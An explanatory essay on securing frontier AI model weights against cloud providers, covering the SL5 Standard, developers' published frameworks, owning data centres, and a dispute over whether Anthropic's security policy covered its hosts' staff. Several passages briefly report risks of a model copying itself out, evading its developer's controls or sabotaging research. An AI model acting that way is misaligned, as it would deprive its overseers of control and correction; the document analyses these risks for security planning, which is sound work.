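- Only staff with the highest of five private clearance levels may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.
- Everyone else, including vendors, needs an escort, and the operator logs what they do.
- The company interviews these staff and their references before clearing them, and screens them again every 13 months.
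- The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets, with interlocking doors, shielding against radio leaks and no wireless devices.
- The operator tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them, inspects critical hardware for tampering, and keeps track of its suppliers' own suppliers.

Thiergart and colleagues don't say whether a commercial cloud could comply. An ordinary cloud region almost certainly couldn't, because the provider manages it through a control plane with outside connections, and technicians without these clearances maintain the machines.

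A building that a provider set aside for one developer might comply with the SL5 Standard if the provider moved the control plane inside the isolated network and vetted the staff. Hyperscalers have some experience running isolated clouds. For example, Anthropic offers a version of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users need government clearances and have to work from approved networks. But those clouds may not have the egress limits or the accelerators that the standard requires. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company's vetting can match the government's.

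The standard lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. If that person worked for the provider, the developer would again be relying mainly on the provider's word.

### Training in more than one building

Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility. Developers who want to move more data than the egress limit allows have to transport it on encrypted drives. No network may connect two enclaves directly, so a thief who broke into one would have no direct network path to another, which is useful if different providers host them.

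The rule is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates at nearly every step. If a step took ten seconds and a courier exchanged drives once a day, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work this way, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

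They have not decided whether the rule is necessary. Other parts of the SL5 network may use encrypted links between buildings, with two encryption devices from different makers in series. It is unclear whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. If they could, developers might be able to connect enclaves. Otherwise, a developer would have to fit each training run into one building or find a training method that tolerates long delays.

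### What AI developers publish

Anthropic's main framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since version 3 has called for regular reports on the risks of the company's models. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each protection level. Anthropic found those lists too rigid, so information on how it protects the weights is now in the risk reports.

The February 2026 report lists "cloud infrastructure compromise" among six categories of attack on the weights, which also include physical and supply-chain attacks. Anthropic's threat model therefore includes the cloud. But the phrase could mean the theft of Anthropic's own cloud accounts, a break-in at Amazon, or both, and the report's appendix on weight security doesn't specify which.

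The appendix also doesn't specify whether a provider's employees count as insiders. If they do, Anthropic probably doesn't claim to stop the most dangerous ones, because it excludes insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. An engineer with broad authority over a provider's control plane might well fit that description. The exclusion also puts Anthropic's stated goal somewhat below RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

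State-backed attackers are a similar case. Anthropic excludes state programmes that "specifically target us", and elsewhere excludes state attackers that use new and sophisticated methods. A group like Storm-0558, which was after officials' email, might come across a developer's weights by chance. The first exclusion wouldn't obviously cover that group, but the second might. Anthropic has removed some security details from the public version, so it may have considered these points.

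The August 2026 report argues that if one of Anthropic's models tried to copy itself out, the company would catch it and could limit the harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepted that current risks were low but doubted that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping, citing the hacking tests in which the company had overlooked its models' internet access. Catching an escape from a rented cluster may also depend on the provider's logs. If so, the report's argument also relies in part on the provider not being compromised.

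According to thezvi, the report also describes an internal-only model that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best public model at the time. The weights most worth stealing may therefore belong to a model that no customer can use, and rules that apply only to released models would not cover it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules for advanced AI. It describes controls for "network, device, and personnel risks". Under it, OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption in storage and in transit, detailed logs and approval by several people. The security programme follows four ISO standards, two of them specific to cloud services.

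This wording would apply equally to a data centre that OpenAI owned or one it rented, and it is unclear whether "personnel" includes technicians at Microsoft or Oracle. OpenAI's 2024 list of future measures was more specific and treated the provider's engineers and technicians as possible insiders.

The newer framework does cover attackers that could compromise the provider. Its highest tier for hacking ability, which resembles the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra, is for models that can break into well-defended systems by themselves. Those systems presumably include a hyperscaler's hypervisor. The framework's risks also include a model that evades its developer's controls. For a model in that tier, OpenAI would need evidence about the provider's isolation even if it trusted all of the provider's staff.

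Google DeepMind has the clearest technical requirement among the developers. Its Frontier Safety Framework specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models, according to Gekker and colleagues. A tenant that adopted this rule would be treating its provider almost as an adversary. But DeepMind's provider is Google, which also designs many of the chips, so the rule mainly protects DeepMind against individual employees and intruders in other parts of the company.

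### What Amazon and Microsoft say as hosts

Amazon develops its own AI models and hosts other companies' models. Its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), presents Amazon's cloud as one of the protections. All the accelerator machines Amazon uses there for its models run on the Nitro System, which gives them "confidential computing properties natively across the fleet". Amazon's own key service protects the keys for stored model data and the copies saved during training.

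The statement about Nitro explicitly includes accelerator machines, unlike the claims that NCC Group reviewed, but it is still Amazon's description of its own product. The arrangement makes sense for Amazon's models because Amazon owns the weights, runs the hardware and manages the keys. A tenant that copied it would depend on Amazon's hardware, Amazon's key service and Amazon's assurances about both. The tenant would in effect be leaving a compromised provider out of its threat model.

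Microsoft also sells its own models while hosting other companies'. Its most revealing public statement as a host is its 2025 testimony to the French Senate about US demands for customers' data. A European developer that takes this testimony seriously has to plan both for dishonest Microsoft employees and for Microsoft, even as an honest company, obeying a US order. Vetting staff more strictly would not reduce the second risk.

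### Owning the data centre

A developer could instead remove the provider from its threat model by building and running its own data centre. This would eliminate some of the ways a provider can fail, but the developer would have to handle the rest itself.

| What can go wrong at a provider | What happens to the risk in the developer's own data centre |
|---|---|
| A flaw lets one tenant reach another | No other tenants, but the developer's own agents may still attack from inside |
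| An outsider gets into the control plane | Remains, and the developer now has to build and defend the control plane |
| An employee abuses access | Remains, with the developer's own technicians and contractors |
| The company's leaders take the weights, or a government compels the company | No provider's leaders to worry about; a government has to approach the developer, which can contest the order |
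| Someone has tampered with hardware | Remains, and the developer has to inspect the equipment |

Staffing is the most immediate difficulty. RAND recommends that an SL3 developer have at least two dozen security staff or 5% of its workforce, whichever is greater. At SL4 it recommends about 100, including at least ten with first-hand experience with the hacking groups of capable states. A hyperscaler already employs such people, and a developer would have to compete for them.

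The SL5 Standard's two-person rule requires many more cleared staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people in one data hall around the clock takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Ten halls would take 84. Each of these workers is also a possible insider, and RAND warns that capable states train agents to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. A developer that hired quickly to replace its provider's technicians could end up with a less trustworthy team than the provider's.

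The developer would also take over responsibility for the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to tell chipmakers during the design stage which security features they need, because nobody can add them later. A hyperscaler that designs its own chips, or buys them in greater numbers, probably has more influence over those features than the developer does.

Attackers can get in through ordinary equipment. RAND cites the breach of the retailer Target, in which thieves entered the network through the heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. A tenant leaves the air conditioning to its provider, while an owner has to choose the contractor and make sure that the contractor's connection can't reach the weights.

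Construction is also a risk, because builders could hide devices in the building before there is anything to guard. In 1985, the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices in the concrete. A developer would have to supervise its builders or search the finished building, which takes time. Shielding and clean power supplies also have to be part of the original design, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a developer can't add such features at short notice.

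Whether ownership is worth this effort depends on which attackers the developer wants to stop. Against criminal groups, an experienced hyperscaler is probably safer than a developer's first data centre, if the developer can get good evidence about the hyperscaler. At SL4, the advantage shifts towards a building the developer controls, because RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can meet the requirements. The developer could also lease a building, install its own control plane and hire its own guards. This would avoid some of the construction work and satisfy RAND's rule against leaving security to the building's owner, but the landlord would still know the building better than the developer.

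A secure data centre protects only the copies of a model's weights stored inside it. If a developer trained a model in its own data centre but sold access through hyperscalers' clouds, as Anthropic sells access to Claude, the weights would be on the hyperscalers' machines from the day of release. To remove its providers from the threat model, the developer would have to serve every customer from its own data centres or keep its most dangerous models for internal use.

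## The dispute over whether Anthropic's security commitment covered its cloud providers

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. On the same day, Oliver Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), because executives at those three companies could have someone steal Claude's weights. Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where he posted the argument. Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky and the company's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, replied there.

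They mixed up the questions of what Anthropic had promised, whether a provider could take the weights, and whether one would try. Both employees held that the promise didn't cover a theft ordered by a provider's executives. The exchange didn't settle whether the promise's wording supported them, or whether such a theft would succeed or was at all likely.

### What Anthropic promised

The commitment was in version 2.2 of the policy, which applied from May 14, 2025 until February 2026. It concerned AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's name for a set of protections, which is separate from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 was meant for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and listed the attackers it meant.

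| Anthropic aimed to stop | Anthropic did not aim to stop |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorists | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks |
| "Internal employees", if they are only "basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a state |
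| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | |

The word "sophisticated" refers to an insider's access, not their skill. A footnote defines a basic insider as one with neither lasting nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. An engineer who maintains those systems is therefore a sophisticated insider, even if they are not very skilled.

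Anthropic amended its security commitment on May 14, 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The earlier wording would have covered an Amazon executive who stole the weights for Amazon, whether one called that person an insider or a corporate spy. The dispute therefore depends heavily on the amendment.

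Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. Critics at the time were less sure that it was minor, since nobody outside the company knew how many employees had the access in question. They also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. The timing gave them some reason to suspect this, but they had no other evidence, and Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary measures.

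Anthropic explained the change by the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The danger from weapons came mainly from many people using a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thought more likely to result from a jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's refusals, than from theft. The other danger was that a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher might sabotage the company from inside, which would not require anyone to steal it. Critics answered that stolen weights could spread further and that a less careful developer could use them to speed up its own research.

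### Habryka's argument

Habryka's case has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for the companies that host Claude.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
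4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic is not protected against a group it said it would stop. The commitment's only leeway is the phrase "most attackers' attempts", which might allow for a few failures. The argument doesn't require the theft to be likely, because Anthropic listed attackers by type and didn't limit the commitment to those with a strong motive.

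Habryka's concern was whether the policy meant anything if Anthropic could fall short of it without saying so. He didn't think the company had been reckless. He had long considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two before he published it.

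Nobody in the exchange disputed that the providers held the weights. Habryka inferred this from the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude. The evidence is imperfect because a cloud service can accept a request in one region and process it in another, but his argument holds if the weights were in even one of the providers' data centers. He also thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in those data centers, or access logs that the provider couldn't alter.

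Clinton replied that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to all of its deployment environments, with no exceptions for the cloud providers, but he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. In this reply, he rejected Habryka's conclusion without identifying a false premise. Habryka asked whether Clinton meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support, and agreed that Anthropic would be keeping its promise if so.

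According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May amendment dealt with the concern, and made some other remarks off the record. So Clinton did not publicly argue that the weights were safe from a provider's executives. His two answers are consistent if Anthropic applied the same protections everywhere but didn't design them to stop sophisticated insiders.

The report Anthropic published when it activated ASL-3 is consistent with this. It lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the ways thieves might reach the weights, and it requires partners to have their own protections against insiders. However, under physical attacks, it mentions office break-ins and the coercion of employees but not data halls.

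### Who counts as an insider

The amendment addresses Habryka's objection only if "insider" can mean someone at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Karnofsky thought it could, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including vendors and repair staff. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons whoever employs them, and that a company already has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them.

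Habryka had put the question to between 5 and 15 acquaintances, many with some background in security, and to several AI chatbots. He reported that nobody outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's reading natural. These responses are fair evidence of how an outsider would understand the policy, though not of what Anthropic meant. A commenter also searched RAND's report on securing weights, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance. The report almost always used "insider" for employees, although one passage gave employees only as an example of insiders.

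The wording of the policy favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and its explanation of the amendment referred to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Its rules for the level below ASL-3 covered insiders under "Workforce" and vendors under "Supply chain". Anthropic also promised to document how models would meet the ASL-3 standard in a partner's environment, a promise that would mean little if the partner's whole staff were exempt.

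Karnofsky's reading fits the policy's purpose better. He was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and didn't think theft by a large American technology company would add much to that risk. The definitions in the footnote also depend on what a person can access, regardless of who employs them.

Under the policy, where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. This makes it hard for an outsider to prove a violation. Habryka could show that the natural reading covered the providers, but the company could adopt the other reading and still follow its own rules.

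The two readings differ by at least a factor of 20 in how many people they exempt, going by rough personal estimates. Habryka understood Karnofsky's definition to include some 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas the readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He expected more people to meet the definition at Anthropic than at its partners.

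Habryka pointed out that the footnote concerns access to the systems that process the weights, which many more people have. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way.

Karnofsky conceded that the people Anthropic had promised to stop included a partner's employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. This was the most important concession in the exchange because it narrows the exemption. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees, but added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

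The table shows whom Anthropic promised to stop under each reading.

| Possible thief | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders are anyone with access to the machines | As in the second reading, but only with authorised access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's technician, acting alone | Unclear, since no group on the list quite fits | Exempt | Promised to stop |
| Provider's engineer who is authorised to handle the weights | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt |
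| Espionage team sent by a provider's executive | Promised to stop | Exempt if the executive or the team can get access | Promised to stop, unless someone involved is authorised |
| Criminal group using a provider engineer's stolen account | Promised to stop | Promised to stop | Promised to stop |

Karnofsky's final position (the last column) is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. The scenario would be out of scope only if the executives or their team had authorised access to the weights, and Habryka thought that unlikely for most of them. He was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, but wasn't confident either.

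The last row of the table matters even to someone who accepts every exemption. Anthropic can decide that it doesn't aim to stop a dishonest engineer at a provider, but it did promise to stop organised criminals, who often take over an engineer's account. From inside the provider's systems, a theft through a hijacked account could look the same as a theft by the engineer. Anthropic therefore needed good evidence about what a provider's engineers could reach, regardless of how "insider" is interpreted.

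### Whether a provider could take the weights

Habryka's main evidence was Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs on confidential inference. Most of the measures it calls for weren't standard practice in data centres, so he inferred that Anthropic's providers didn't have all of them in place. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because large customers can negotiate arrangements that ordinary tenants don't get, and Clinton had declined to describe Anthropic's arrangements.

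One commenter replied by citing Amazon's Nitro System, which is meant to keep operators away from customers' data. This is a good reply to the worry about an engineer acting alone, but a weaker one to the worry about an executive, who could order changes to Nitro's software. Habryka didn't think current data-centre hardware would withstand a team with unlimited physical access.

In an earlier discussion of the same charge, another critic objected that Habryka hadn't named any specific weakness. The critic argued that companies without perfect protection rely on a mixture of guards, audits and procedures, which Habryka hadn't shown to be inadequate, and that the same providers also hold classified data for the US government. Habryka answered that Claude ran mostly in ordinary data centres, not in the ones built for classified data. He offered 2-to-1 odds that an independent expert would agree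 with him, a bet that makes sense only for someone at least 67% sure.

Habryka was probably right that a cloud provider acting as a company could steal Claude's weights, though nobody has demonstrated such a theft. The TEE.fail attack on server processors requires access to the hardware and to the host's operating system, and a provider has both. But the researchers didn't test the machines that run Claude, and the public still can't tell which protections those machines had in November 2025.

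### Whether anyone would try

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executives' approval. He also thought executives were unlikely to approve such theft, at least until AI was far more capable than it was in 2025.

Habryka agreed that it was unlikely. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a corporate espionage team capable of stealing the weights. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He gave no method for these estimates. He thought a theft of weights would cause a scandal about as big as the one over Volkswagen programming its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, so it would be a very big deal but not unprecedented.

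He also described a case in which the theft might look profitable. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and that stealing Claude's weights raises its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft pays only if getting caught costs less than 30% of that value.

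A critic replied that executives wouldn't make this calculation, because the theft would be a serious crime that could send them to prison and would permanently damage the company. That seems right for most executives most of the time. Amazon and Google had also invested in Anthropic, so a theft could have hurt their own investments. The Volkswagen case shows only that managers at a large company sometimes commit a crime that looks foolish afterwards.

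A year without a publicly reported attempt would be weak evidence about who was right. If Habryka's 6% estimate is correct, the chance of no attempt in a year is 94%, so that outcome is almost as likely on his estimate as on Karnofsky's more sceptical view. A successful theft might also stay secret.

The difference affects a developer's estimate of its risk. If the chance of an attempt is 6% a year and half of attempts succeed, the developer faces a 3% annual risk from its providers' leaders alone. In the invented example used earlier to compare protections, leaders and governments together accounted for only 0.4%. A developer that accepted Habryka's figure would have to treat its providers' executives as one of the largest threats to the weights, and confidential computing would offer little protection against them.

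### What later versions changed

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the policy. He thought the best was to add an explicit exception for major cloud providers. Otherwise, Anthropic could use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider." Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising the policy in its next version, and that he had come to doubt whether it should go into so much detail.

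Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and removed the detail. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, doesn't list the attackers in scope and no longer mentions corporate espionage teams. It still uses the word "insiders" but doesn't define it. It includes none of Habryka's three repairs, but it no longer contains the contradiction he complained of, because Anthropic removed the promise that created it.

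For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic now plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures. It recommends that all developers of such models make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make individuals or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation includes precautions against "opportunistic theft". Under this wording, a theft by Microsoft would matter mainly if the weights later reached such people, which is close to what Karnofsky had said the policy was for.

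The recommendations for more powerful models come closer to covering the providers. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 and should plan for the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers under such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so at that level Anthropic's hosts would count as possible attackers.

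However, Anthropic presents this as a recommendation that it can't commit to following alone. The recommendations also include limits on what a developer's staff, including its chief executive, can do with its models, but they don't mention the chief executive of the company that owns the machines. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report keeps the earlier exclusion of insiders with access to the systems that process weights.
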